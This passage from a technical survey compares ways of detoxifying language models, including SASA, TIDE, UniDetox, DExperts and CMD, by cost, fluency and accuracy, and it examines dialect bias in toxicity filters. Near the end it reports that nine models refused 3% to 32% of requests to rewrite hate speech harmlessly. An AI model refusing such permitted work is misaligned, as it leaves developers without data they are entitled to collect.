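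It is also unclear how much the steering contributes. The steered and unsteered GPT-2 texts were both almost free of toxicity, with average Detoxify scores of 0.003 and 0.008. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on unsteered texts only at a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the rate used for the results in the table. At the lower rate, toxicity probability was 6 to 13 percentage points lower with steered text than with unsteered text, but LLaMA2's was still 35% with steered text, compared with 14% in the table. An unsteered run at the higher rate would separate the effect of steering from that of heavier training.

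UniDetox looks riskier for models that have already had safety training. At the lower learning rate, the toxicity of LLaMA2's chat version rose slightly, from 39% to 44% as measured by Detoxify, and its output perplexity rose from 3.8 to 14.6. Fine-tuning on raw GPT-2 text may have undone some of what the chat model had learned.

### SASA: a boundary inside the model

Ko and colleagues' method, SASA, does not use a toxic model. It detects toxicity from the vectors that the language model already computes. They run about two million labeled comments through the model and keep the vector at the last token of each. They then calculate the flat boundary that best separates the toxic vectors from the non-toxic ones. The formula uses only the average of each group and the spread around those averages, so it requires no gradient training.

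During generation, the program tries out each likely next token and measures on which side of the boundary the text would then fall, and how far from it. The softmax function turns these distances into shares m, and the new logit is

z + β · m

Suppose "stranger" and "mystery" each have a share of 0.4 and "idiot" has 0.2. With β = 10, their logits rise by 4, 4 and 2, and the probability of "idiot" falls from 9.0% to 1.3%. Ko and colleagues use values of β up to 500, where a difference of 0.01 between two shares adds 5 more to one logit than to the other. In one example from the paper, the probability of "and" drops from 58% to zero and that of "even" rises from 4% to 99%.

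On the "challenging" prompts, SASA at β = 500 lowered the toxicity probability of Llama 2 7B from 97.4% to 44.7% and raised output perplexity from 5.28 to 7.20. RAD, a 2023 method that scores candidate tokens with a separate reward model, lowered the probability to 49.9%, with a perplexity of 7.33. On GPT-2 Large, SASA also produced less toxic text than RAD, but its perplexity was higher (15.4 compared with 10.3).

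The boundary seems to work better in an instruction-tuned model. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, toxicity probability fell from 89.2% to 17.1%. Ko and colleagues suggest that an aligned model's vectors contain more information about toxicity, but they don't report perplexity for this model, so the effect on fluency is unknown. They describe the method as self-detoxification because it uses no other model. It still needs comments labeled by humans, though accuracy levels off at around 500,000 of them.

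### Test-time detoxification: changing the prompt's vectors

Saglam and Kalogerias leave the next-word probabilities alone and adjust the input. A language model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding. Their 2026 method, TIDE, looks for small changes to these vectors that make the continuation less toxic. The toxicity score comes from an outside service, so the program can't compute a gradient and has to estimate one by trial. It adds random noise Uᵢ to the embeddings X several times, has the model write a continuation each time, and compares the scores:

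g = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (score(X + μUᵢ) − score(X)) / μ ] · Uᵢ

It then moves the embeddings a fixed distance against g and repeats the process until the score is below 0.5.

Suppose the program is adjusting a single number, the score starts at 0.80, and μ is 0.1. Noise of +1 lowers the score to 0.70, which contributes (−0.10 / 0.1) · 1 = −1. Noise of −0.5 raises it to 0.84, which contributes (0.04 / 0.1) · (−0.5) = −0.2. The average is −0.6, so the program increases the number. The changes are so small that the nearest token to each adjusted vector is still the original one, so the prompt's text stays the same.

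On the "challenging" prompts, with three samples at temperature 0.1, TIDE lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 63.9% to 0.3%, while output perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. RAD reached 12.0% at a similar perplexity. But TIDE tries to lower the same Perspective score used to evaluate it, so a result near zero is almost guaranteed. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored the same continuations with Detoxify, expected maximum toxicity was nearly the same for TIDE (0.114) and RAD (0.121). TIDE's lead was larger on Qwen3-4B, at 0.091 compared with 0.237.

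These tests omit a simpler baseline, which is to draw many ordinary continuations and return the least toxic one. With eight noisy copies per round and about three rounds, TIDE generates and scores some 29 continuations for each prompt to GPT-2 Large, so a fair comparison would give the baseline 29 draws. At temperature 0.1 most of those draws would be nearly identical, so TIDE may well do better. At temperature 1 ordinary draws vary a lot, and TIDE needs about 160 continuations in all because it averages over eight per copy.

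Saglam and Kalogerias also found that SASA hardly works at temperature 0.1, where it lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 63.9% to 62.1%. At that temperature, the top token is usually so far ahead that SASA's adjustment doesn't change which token is chosen.

### What each method costs to run

The ratios in the table compare each method with the untouched model on the same hardware.

| Method | Preparation | Generation time |
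|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | None | One extra prediction per attribute for every token |
| DExperts | 3 to 16 hours of training, depending on the experts' size | 2.0 to 3.6 times as long |
| GeDi | Training a class-conditioned model | 2.9 times |
| Toxic model from self-generated text | Writing 130,000 documents | 1.4 times |
| SASA | Running about two million comments through the model | 1.1 times (Llama 2 7B), 1.4 times (GPT-2 Large) |
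| TIDE | Choosing settings for each model | 3 to 9 seconds per prompt on average |
| UniDetox | About 4.4 hours of training | No change |

Self-generated toxic text avoids labeling costs but still has computing costs. *Leashing the Inner Demons* estimates 12 hours per 5,000 documents on one graphics card, so its 130,000 documents took about 13 days at that rate. The 650 labeled comments that were enough for DExperts would be cheaper for most developers.

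TIDE is the slowest of these methods per request. Its median time is lower than its average (1.6 seconds versus 4.4 with GPT-2 Large) because a few very toxic prompts take many rounds. RAD needed between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds for the same prompts. TIDE also has to call a toxicity classifier while the user waits.

Fine-tuning saves time over steering only if the model will write enough text. GPT-2 Large takes 0.094 seconds to generate a 20-token continuation, so self-debiasing, with six extra predictions per token, would add about 0.56 seconds if they ran one after another. At that rate, the added time would exceed UniDetox's 4.4 hours of preparation after roughly 28,000 continuations, which a busy service could produce within a day. With steering, though, a developer can change the strength for each request or switch it off. If the developer releases the model's weights, everyone else can switch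 it off too, and only a method that changes the weights will still have an effect.

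## Measuring what detoxification costs in perplexity, fluency and ability

Added running time is the easiest drawback of detoxification to measure. Damage to the text or to the model's abilities is harder to measure because the usual tests can give very different results for the same method. For DExperts, which steers generation with an expert and an anti-expert, one test shows no damage, while another shows perplexity nearly doubling.

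### Why the measurements of DExperts disagree

| Base model | Measure | Untouched | With DExperts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Fluency, human raters | – | – | No difference |
| GPT-2 Large | Output perplexity | 25.45 | 32.41 | +27% |
| GPT-2 XL | Output perplexity | 41.29 | 65.90 | +60% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Validation perplexity | 10.18 | 19.87 | +95% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Accuracy on nine tasks | 54.3% | 46.2% | −8.1 points |

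Liu and colleagues, who invented DExperts, made the first two measurements. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made the third in *CMD*, and Wang and colleagues made the last two when they compared DExperts with SGEAT.

The two output perplexities start far apart, at 25.45 and 41.29, although the base models are closely related. Liu and colleagues used only non-toxic prompts, unlike Tang and colleagues, and the scoring may also differ. Tang and colleagues also built their own version of DExperts. On non-toxic prompts it halved toxicity probability, from 25.6% to 12.6%, while the original cut it by three-quarters. Their version probably had poor settings, since it removed less toxicity and raised perplexity more. Small experts can't be the reason, because Tang and colleagues used the largest GPT-2 for both experts, and in the original tests larger experts gave lower perplexity.

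The same setting can also raise perplexity much more in one model than in another. Lu and colleagues tested a version of DExperts with only an anti-expert. At a strength of 1.8, output perplexity quadrupled for GPT-2 XL, from 17.28 to 69.27, but rose by only about half for OPT-6.7B, from 17.30 to 25.92.

Liu and colleagues average the perplexities of separate continuations, so a few bad ones can produce most of a rise in output perplexity. If 99 continuations have a perplexity of 25 and a garbled one has 800, the average is 32.75, close to the figure for DExperts. In their sentiment-control tests, PPLM, an older method that adjusts a model's internal vectors during generation, had a very high average because of occasional continuations with extreme perplexity. Reporting the median with the mean would reveal such cases.

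Validation perplexity rose most, partly because it was measured on a different version of the method. When DExperts generates text, nucleus sampling first removes the base model's unlikely tokens, giving them zero probability. Some of these tokens occur in human text, so validation perplexity would be infinite with this step. Wang and colleagues report a finite number, so they must have left the step out. The experts' unreliable logits for rare words then count in full. Perplexity rose from 10.18 to 19.87, which means that the geometric mean probability of the next human-written token fell from 9.8% to 5.0%, but nucleus sampling would have removed some of those tokens during generation.

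Wang and colleagues also used experts trained on web documents instead of online comments, so the gap between 27% and 95% doesn't come from the choice of measure alone.

The loss of accuracy is a more practical concern. These tests usually check which answer the model gives the highest probability, and steering can change that even when none of the answers is toxic. The steered model scored 46.2%, slightly below the 46.7% of an unsteered model a tenth of its size. A developer can avoid this loss by switching off steering for such tasks. Validation perplexity is a poor guide to accuracy. Banning a list of words made perplexity infinite but left accuracy at 54.3%.

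Human raters found no loss of fluency in DExperts, but they judged short continuations of only 120 prompts and could call two continuations equally fluent. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, and a surprising text can still be readable. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a prompt about a couple in a photo booth ends with the woman watching the man. The DExperts continuation is odd but grammatical. The man plays drums on a rooftop patio, and then his girlfriend wakes him up.

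In other human tests, the loss in quality ranged from none to clear. Yang and colleagues report average fluency ratings of 3.86 out of 5 for GPT-2 and 3.71 for DExperts. In the dialogue tests by Zheng and colleagues, raters preferred CLICK for fluency in 18% of comparisons and DExperts in 18%, although DExperts' output perplexity was 38% higher. Tang and colleagues' raters, however, found CMD more coherent in 43% of comparisons and DExperts in 11%. DExperts probably makes text slightly worse, but the loss is hard to notice in a single short continuation.

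### When low perplexity means repetitive text

Low output perplexity can be a sign of repetition, so researchers also report diversity, which is the number of distinct two- or three-word sequences in a prompt's continuations divided by the length of those continuations.

Suppose a model writes "returns the tools he borrows" and "returns the tools he likes". The two continuations have ten words but only five distinct pairs of adjacent words, so the score is 5 / 10 = 0.5. If the second continuation were "shouts at every passing dog", there would be eight distinct pairs and the score would be 0.8.

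GeDi failed in different ways in two sets of tests, and measuring only output perplexity or only diversity would have missed one of the failures. In the dialogue tests, it had a lower output perplexity than DExperts, Director and CRINGE, but its diversity was only 0.15 for three-word sequences, compared with 0.46 after ordinary fine-tuning on clean replies. The gap for word pairs was similar. On GPT-2 Large, its diversity hardly changed, but its output perplexity more than doubled, to 60.03.

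Zheng and colleagues' raters didn't notice the repetition. They preferred CLICK for fluency in 25% of comparisons and GeDi in 23%. A rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell that the model gives nearly the same reply every time it gets the same prompt.

Repetition can also make a model look less toxic. If each reply has a 3% chance of being toxic, 25 independent replies give a toxicity probability of 53%. If the model instead repeats a single reply 25 times, the toxicity probability is only 3%, although each user faces the same risk. GeDi's low toxicity probability of 0.187 in the dialogue tests may therefore come partly from its lack of variety. The share of all continuations that are toxic avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much the continuations differ from each other.

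High diversity doesn't prove quality either, because nonsense is also varied. In the CLICK experiments, the worst way of pairing examples gave both the highest diversity (0.52) and the highest perplexity of any CLICK version. Tang and colleagues left diversity out of their main results because they had seen unreadable text score highly. This is a good reason not to rely on diversity alone, but leaving it out also hides repetition.

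Diversity scores are as hard to compare across papers as perplexities. Liu et al. and Lu et al. describe the measure in almost the same words, yet unmodified GPT-2 models score 0.85 for word pairs in the first paper and 0.43 in the second.

### Can detoxification improve the text?

CMD, which detoxifies a prompt before continuing it, lowered output perplexity for all five models that Tang and colleagues tested, including GPT-2 XL, where it fell from 41.29 to 30.38. They take this as a sign of better text, but the drop could have several other causes.

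One is the way they chose the training data, using perplexity to narrow 15,000 toxic prompts down to 10,000. The wording of the cleaned prompts also has a large effect. When a paraphrasing tool cleaned the prompts, GPT-2 XL had an output perplexity of 32.84 without any CMD training, almost as low as with it. When other tools masked and refilled the toxic words, the perplexity was 44.58.

Training on generated text also tends to make a model's output more predictable. In the same test, SGEAT lowered output perplexity by 20%, to 32.98. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, SGEAT raised validation perplexity by 10% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Whether SGEAT appears to improve or worsen a model therefore depends on which perplexity is reported.

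CMD's toxicity and perplexity scores may also benefit from a stock sentence. One sample question for the human raters uses a prompt about a man with an eel stuck in his backside, and what appears to be CMD's answer contains only a note that there isn't enough context. Such a note is harmless and could be easy to predict, so if the model writes it often, it could improve both scores without helping the user. A diversity score or a count of these notes would show how much they contribute.

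Yang and colleagues' method, which adjusts a few of the model's parameters during generation, reached a perplexity of 22.64, compared with 25.45 for unmodified GPT-2 Large. They suggest that the toxicity classifier also guides the model toward more natural sentences. But their program regenerates any continuation with a perplexity above a threshold, here 30, and this filtering largely ensures a low average. Human raters rated the method's fluency 3.77, slightly below GPT-2's 3.86.

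*CausalDetox* (2026), which reduces toxicity by changing the activity of selected parts of a model, measures perplexity with the base model itself. In some tests, the detoxified model's output has a lower perplexity than the base model's own. This means the text is more predictable to the base model than what it normally writes, which would also be true of clichés, so the result can't show that the text is better.

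Fluency classifiers, which judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, can fail to distinguish between systems. Tang and colleagues measured an output perplexity of 200.12 for GeDi, nearly five times that of unmodified GPT-2 XL, but a fluency classifier accepted 77.3% of GeDi's output and 75.1% of GPT-2 XL's. *Text Detoxification* (2025), which tests methods for rewriting toxic messages, found that all of them had fluency scores close to or above those of human rewrites. The scores were too similar to separate the best methods.

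### What each further reduction costs

The first reduction in toxicity usually degrades the model least, but this isn't visible in a total. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on the same model with the same prompts, so we can calculate how much each additional reduction degrades it. "Retries" means that the program generates each continuation up to four times, stopping when Perspective accepts one.

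| Method | Toxicity probability | Validation perplexity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 59% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DAPT | 43% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| Retries | 39% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| SGEAT, augmented | 37% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| SGEAT and retries | 21% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| DExperts | 18% | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| SGEAT and DExperts | 14% | 20.21 | 44.9% |

DAPT lowers toxicity probability by 16 percentage points and raises perplexity by 0.22, or about 0.014 per point. SGEAT lowers toxicity probability by another 6 points and raises perplexity by another 0.79, or 0.13 per point, which is almost ten times DAPT's rate. Compared with SGEAT, DExperts lowers toxicity probability by 19 more points and raises perplexity by 8.68 more, or 0.46 per point.

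SGEAT with retries offers the best trade-off in the table if time doesn't matter. It comes within 3 points of DExperts and keeps the perplexity and accuracy of SGEAT alone. But each continuation can take four times as long to generate, compared with three times for DExperts. Retries don't alter the model's predictions, so they can't change its perplexity, and the table would not show any harm they did to the text.

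These ratios of perplexity increase to toxicity reduction apply only to this model. For the largest model (530 billion parameters), DAPT lowers toxicity probability by 10 points and raises perplexity by 1.05, while SGEAT lowers toxicity probability by 16 points and raises perplexity by 1.59. Both raise perplexity by about 0.10 per point, so DAPT no longer has an advantage. An increase of 1 also matters more when a model's perplexity is low. SGEAT's increase of 1.01 is a 10% rise for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, while DAPT's increase of 1.05 is a 17% rise for the largest one. Percentages are therefore better for comparing models.

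### Drawing a trade-off curve

Most methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as α in DExperts, the weight of the unlikelihood loss or the number of training steps. A single result shows only one point on the curve, and the developer may have picked a lucky or an unsuitable one. To draw the whole curve, a developer can:

1. Choose at least five values of the setting, from very mild to clearly too strong, and include the untouched model.
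2. Measure toxicity and quality at each value, using the same prompts, sampling settings and classifier version.
3. Plot quality on one axis and toxicity on the other, then cross out every point that another point beats on both.
4. Choose the least toxic remaining point within a limit on quality, which the developer should set before seeing the results.
5. Measure the chosen version again on new prompts, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck.

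For SGEAT on the 530-billion-parameter model, the first three epochs lower toxicity probability by 16 points and raise perplexity by 1.59. The next two lower toxicity probability by only 4 more points and raise perplexity by another 1.77. Doubling the training data and staying at three epochs lowers toxicity probability by a further 2 points and raises perplexity by 0.06. A developer with a perplexity limit of 8 would choose the larger data set.

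If there is no obvious limit, a developer can look for the point where further reductions in toxicity start to harm fluency much more. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of their sentiment steering this way. They found a similarly smooth curve for toxicity when they varied α from 1.0 to 2.2, and chose 2.0.

When toxicity is plotted against perplexity, the curves for two methods can cross, so reporting only one setting for each could make either one look better. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of DExperts and of their own method on 1,000 prompts. Their method was less toxic when output perplexity was below 27. DExperts reached the lowest toxicity overall, but at a higher perplexity.

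Some researchers try to avoid this choice by combining the two measures. Yang and colleagues average output perplexity with toxicity probability in percent, so a lower score is better. DExperts scores 22.6, and their own method with a threshold of 30 scores 20.8. But the average arbitrarily treats one unit of perplexity as equal to one percentage point of toxicity. If perplexity counted half as much, DExperts would score better.

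### Comparing several methods in 2025 and 2026

Lu and colleagues' 2025 comparison is unusually useful because it reports toxicity, output perplexity, diversity and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows their results for LLaMA2-7B on ToxiGen prompts. They measured toxicity with Detoxify and diversity by counting distinct word pairs.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Diversity | MMLU accuracy |
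|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 58% | 8.56 | 0.42 | 41.7% |
| Short safety instruction | 60% | 15.62 | 0.29 | 42.0% |
| Task Arithmetic | 58% | 9.39 | 0.42 | 41.0% |
| LM-Steer | 47% | 10.18 | 0.36 | 40.8% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 45% | 9.91 | 0.39 | 39.7% |
| UniDetox, low learning rate | 55% | 9.04 | 0.39 | 37.3% |
| UniDetox, high learning rate | 29% | 7.70 | 0.24 | 36.3% |

During generation, LM-Steer changes the vectors that represent words. Task Arithmetic trains a toxic copy of the model and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.

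UniDetox with the high learning rate has the lowest toxicity and perplexity in the table, below even the untouched model, but it also has the lowest diversity and accuracy. If a developer allows a loss of at most 0.05 in diversity and 2.5 points in accuracy, UniDetox does not qualify, and DExperts is the least toxic method that does.

Lu and colleagues also tuned the other methods in a way that favored UniDetox. For LM-Steer, DExperts and Task Arithmetic, they chose the strongest settings that kept output perplexity no more than 10% above that of the UniDetox version with the higher perplexity. For LLaMA2-7B, the limit was about 9.9, so DExperts had to run at a mild strength. A limit on output perplexity restricts methods that make text more surprising but not methods that make it more repetitive. With a minimum diversity requirement instead, DExperts could have run at a greater strength,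 and the high-learning-rate version of UniDetox might not have qualified.

The limit was much looser on Falcon-7B because one version of UniDetox had an output perplexity of 31.61. DExperts had a lower toxicity probability than the best UniDetox version (30% against 33%), higher accuracy (37.9% against 34.0%) and greater diversity (0.38 against 0.23). But its output perplexity was 28.71, compared with 7.85 for that UniDetox version and 10.69 for the untouched model. Without human ratings, it is hard to say whether DExperts or UniDetox wrote better text.

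In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias compared methods on newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B. They plotted maximum toxicity against output perplexity and ran the two steering methods, RAD and SASA, at several strengths, which is fairer than testing each at only one. They found that their own method, TIDE, had the best trade-off in most settings. However, they sampled at temperature 0.1, where even an unmodified model tends to write nearly the same continuation every time. The comparison therefore can't show how much the methods would reduce variety at ordinary temperatures.

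Testing a model's abilities can reveal damage that perplexity might miss. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* measured validation perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on several tasks. EigenShift, a competing method, lowered an instruction-trained Mistral model's accuracy on two sets of school science questions.

Some recent work still omits these checks. Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment in 2026 with the smallest GPT-2. They lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty because the text had been repetitive and unnatural. They measured only toxicity scores, the share of safe outputs and generation time, so a reader can't tell how much the changes improved the text. Every output on ordinary prompts was safe, but each took about 2 seconds instead of 0.2. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold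 slowdown probably comes from their code or hardware.

### How to check a published table

Readers can find many errors in published results with simple arithmetic. Wang and colleagues, for example, made two mistakes that don't change the conclusion. They give DExperts' increase in perplexity as 9.46 in a table and 9.47 in the text, but a rise from 10.18 to 19.87 is 9.69. They also attribute a 9.4-point loss of accuracy to DExperts, but their table lists that loss for DExperts combined with SGEAT, and an 8.1-point loss for DExperts alone.

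The main results table for CMD has more serious problems. These are some of its values for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.70 | 31.10% | 80.50% | 25.61% |
| GeDi | 0.64 | 5.15% | 3.50% | 5.33% |
| SGEAT | 0.73 | 22.25% | 68.00% | 17.17% |
| CMD | 0.26 | 5.50% | 17.00% | 4.22% |

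**The mix of prompts.** Tang and colleagues write that they tested on 9,000 toxic and 1,000 safe prompts. The result for all prompts has to be a weighted average of the results for the two groups, so the share of toxic prompts is

(all − non-toxic) / (toxic − non-toxic)

For the untouched model, the share of toxic prompts works out to (31.10 − 25.61) / (80.50 − 25.61) = 0.10. The other rows also give about 10%. If 90% of the prompts had been toxic, the untouched model's overall toxicity probability would have been 75%. The researchers probably reversed the ratio in the text. They also say that the ratio matches the original data set, but about 22% of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic.

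The test also probably used 2,000 prompts, 200 toxic and 1,800 non-toxic, instead of 10,000. With 200 toxic prompts, every percentage in the toxic-prompt column must be a multiple of 0.5, and 13 of the 14 values in the paper's two main tables are. The exception is DExperts, with 56.13%. With 1,800 non-toxic prompts, the values in the other columns fit as well. For the untouched model, 161 of 200 is 80.50%, 461 of 1,800 is 25.61% and 622 of 2,000 is 31.10%.

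The share of toxic prompts matters for the overall ranking. CMD's toxicity probability is 5.50% on all prompts, but it would be 15.7% if 90% of the prompts were toxic. Its result on toxic prompts would be based on only 34 failures out of 200, so its margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way.

**GeDi's toxicity.** On toxic prompts, GeDi has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.64 and a toxicity probability of 3.5%. Both numbers describe the highest score among the 25 continuations of each prompt. If only 3.5% of prompts have a highest score of 0.5 or more, the average is greatest when those prompts all score 1 and the others score just under 0.5:

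0.035 · 1 + 0.965 · 0.5 = 0.52

An average of 0.64 is therefore impossible. In general, if P is the toxicity probability, expected maximum toxicity must lie between P / 2 and (1 + P) / 2, so an average of 0.64 requires a toxicity probability of at least 28%.

The table alone doesn't show which number is wrong, because each is consistent with the corresponding result for all prompts. If the 0.64 is correct, GeDi did much worse on toxic prompts than the 3.5% suggests. As printed, GeDi has a slightly lower overall toxicity probability than CMD, so the error also affects which method appears to come first.

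CMD's toxicity probability on GPT-2 XL is 5.50% in the main table but 0.32% in two later tables, although expected maximum toxicity (0.18) and output perplexity (30.38) are the same in all three. The two percentages probably measure different things. If 5.50% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation out of 25, the share of all continuations that were toxic must be between 0.22% (5.50% / 25) and 5.50%. The 0.32% falls within this range and would mean that each affected prompt produced about 1.5 toxic continuations on average.

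The same explanation fits the other two models that appear in both kinds of table. Flan-T5 has values of 3.85% and 0.20%, and LLaMA2-7B has 4.30% and 0.31%. The 0.32% is therefore probably the toxic fraction. It can fairly be compared with the 2.89% for GPT-2 XL continuing cleaned prompts, which comes from the same table, but not with toxicity probabilities from other papers.

Given these checks, CMD's lead over GeDi is uncertain, and the test was probably much smaller than the paper describes. The checks don't show that CMD fails, though. Its expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.26, and nothing in the table contradicts that.

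### What to report

A paper or model release that claims to reduce toxicity should include:

- the number of toxic and non-toxic prompts, with separate results for each
- the number and length of continuations, the temperature and the nucleus sampling threshold
- the toxicity classifier and its version, or the date of scoring if it has no version number
- toxicity probability, expected maximum toxicity and the share of all continuations that are toxic
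- validation perplexity on a named text collection
- output perplexity with a named scoring model, as a mean and a median
- diversity across continuations of the same prompt
- accuracy on several tasks, with the score for guessing
- human ratings of fluency, including ties and the number of comparisons
- results at several strengths, and the rule for choosing the final one
- training time and generation time
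- the continuations themselves, so that others can score them again

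## What average scores hide: lost dialects, classifier errors and toxicity that remains

A detoxified model can do well on all of these measures and still be worse for some users. Its low toxicity score may also be partly due to the classifier's mistakes, or the model may start writing toxic text again after a little more training. An average over thousands of prompts doesn't show these problems, so a developer has to test for each one separately.

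### Whose language the model loses

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labeled. Annotators who don't know African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

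A language model can pick up this bias during detoxification. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods, including DAPT, GeDi and PPLM, to GPT-2 Medium. It then measured perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English (the English associated with white Americans), on versions of the same tweets in African American English, and on 1,000 harmless tweets that mention minority groups. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority groups.

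Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between African American English and white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest tested setting. Perplexity exaggerates the damage at such settings, because a few tokens with near-zero probability can dominate it. Some of the overall increase in perplexity also comes from training the detoxification methods on online comments and testing them on tweets.

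Crowd workers noticed the difference too when Xu and colleagues had them compare each model's continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with GPT-2's. After prompts in African American English, every detoxified model was more likely than GPT-2 to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones. One of GeDi's continuations was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Speakers of the dialect may have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer.

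Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar effect when they filtered the original training data. They removed web documents above a chosen Perspective score, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 17%.

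Filtering raised the cross-entropy loss for every group tested, but not equally. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, while the filtered models predicted the sentences about women less well than those about men. Sentences about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group and had the largest increase, so filtering can create a new disadvantage. It also widened an existing gap on tweets, where the loss before filtering was 5.53 for African American English and 4.77 for white-aligned English.

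### SGEAT's milder result

Wang and colleagues ran the test with Wikipedia sentences on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, before and after augmented SGEAT.

| Sentences about | Perplexity before | After | Increase | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 1.1 | 9.5% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 8.8% |
| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 9.6% |
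| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 1.3 | 9.2% |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 10.3% |

Perplexity increases most for Hispanic Americans, but it was also highest for them to begin with, and the percentage increases are similar across groups. SGEAT may be gentler because it discards only half of the documents and starts from a trained model that has already learned about all of these groups.

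The test covers edited sentences about minorities but not text in their dialects, where the earlier studies found large gaps. Self-generated data is unlikely to help there. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to search 12 training corpora for African American English and found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, not counting a corpus of educational text. In C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues used, the share was 0.07%. A model that wrote the dialect at that rate would produce about 70 such documents among SGEAT's 100,000 before filtering. The real number would probably be lower, because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked.

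A small difference in perplexity can also hide a large drop in how often a model writes about a group. Suppose 2% of the documents a model generates mention gay people. A filter keeps half of all documents but only a fifth of these, so their share of the training data falls to 0.8%. If the trained model is then 60% less likely to write each such document, the document's log-probability drops by 0.92. Spread over 500 tokens, that adds only 0.0018 to the loss per token and raises perplexity by about 0.2%.

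Welbl and colleagues prove a general version of this for filtering at generation time. If a filter lets through every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−ln(ε) / n

A large gap in loss is therefore evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. The developer should also count how often the model mentions each group before and after training, and have people judge what it writes about those groups.

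### What newer tests of the filters found

Recent work mostly tests filters and classifiers, not detoxified models. Deas and colleagues tested 16 toxicity, quality and language filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white-aligned English. Some of those removals may be correct, because many texts in the C4 sample that the classifier labeled as African American English were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter should discard.

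Switching from Perspective to Detoxify doesn't remove the dialect bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard English.

The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the classifier. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) measured the share of sentences naming real people that each filter removed. Perspective removed 0.11% to 0.13% for both men and women, of both Western and postcolonial origin. A smaller classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments removed 0.3% of the sentences naming men, but 0.9% of those naming Western women and 0.7% of those naming postcolonial women. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image prompts. One blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% in African American English,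 while another missed toxic prompts more often when they were in dialect.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters with three guardrails, which are models that check text while a system is running. The test used web sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Four of the seven systems flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The filters' true error rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

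Having a model rewrite toxic text can introduce a different imbalance. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to make hate speech harmless. They refused most often when the hate speech targeted a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. A developer who collects rewrites this way will get fewer training pairs about those groups. Preference training can add to the problem if a reward model picks the better text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are on average 4% less accurate on African American English.

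Better labels would address the cause. In the 2019 work, annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were much less likely to call it offensive. A developer who can't relabel the data can compare classifiers by the share of harmless text each one rejects for each group and dialect, then choose the one with the smallest differences.

Another option is to filter each group separately, for example by keeping the less toxic half of the documents that mention gay people. This preserves the group's share of the training data, but lets in more toxic documents if the text about that group really is more toxic.

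### When one classifier selects the data and grades the result

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, 100 of which are toxic. A classifier flags 80 of the toxic texts and 20 of the 900 harmless ones. If training removed exactly the flagged texts, the classifier would flag none of the remaining 900. But 20 of those would still be toxic, and 20 harmless texts would be gone.

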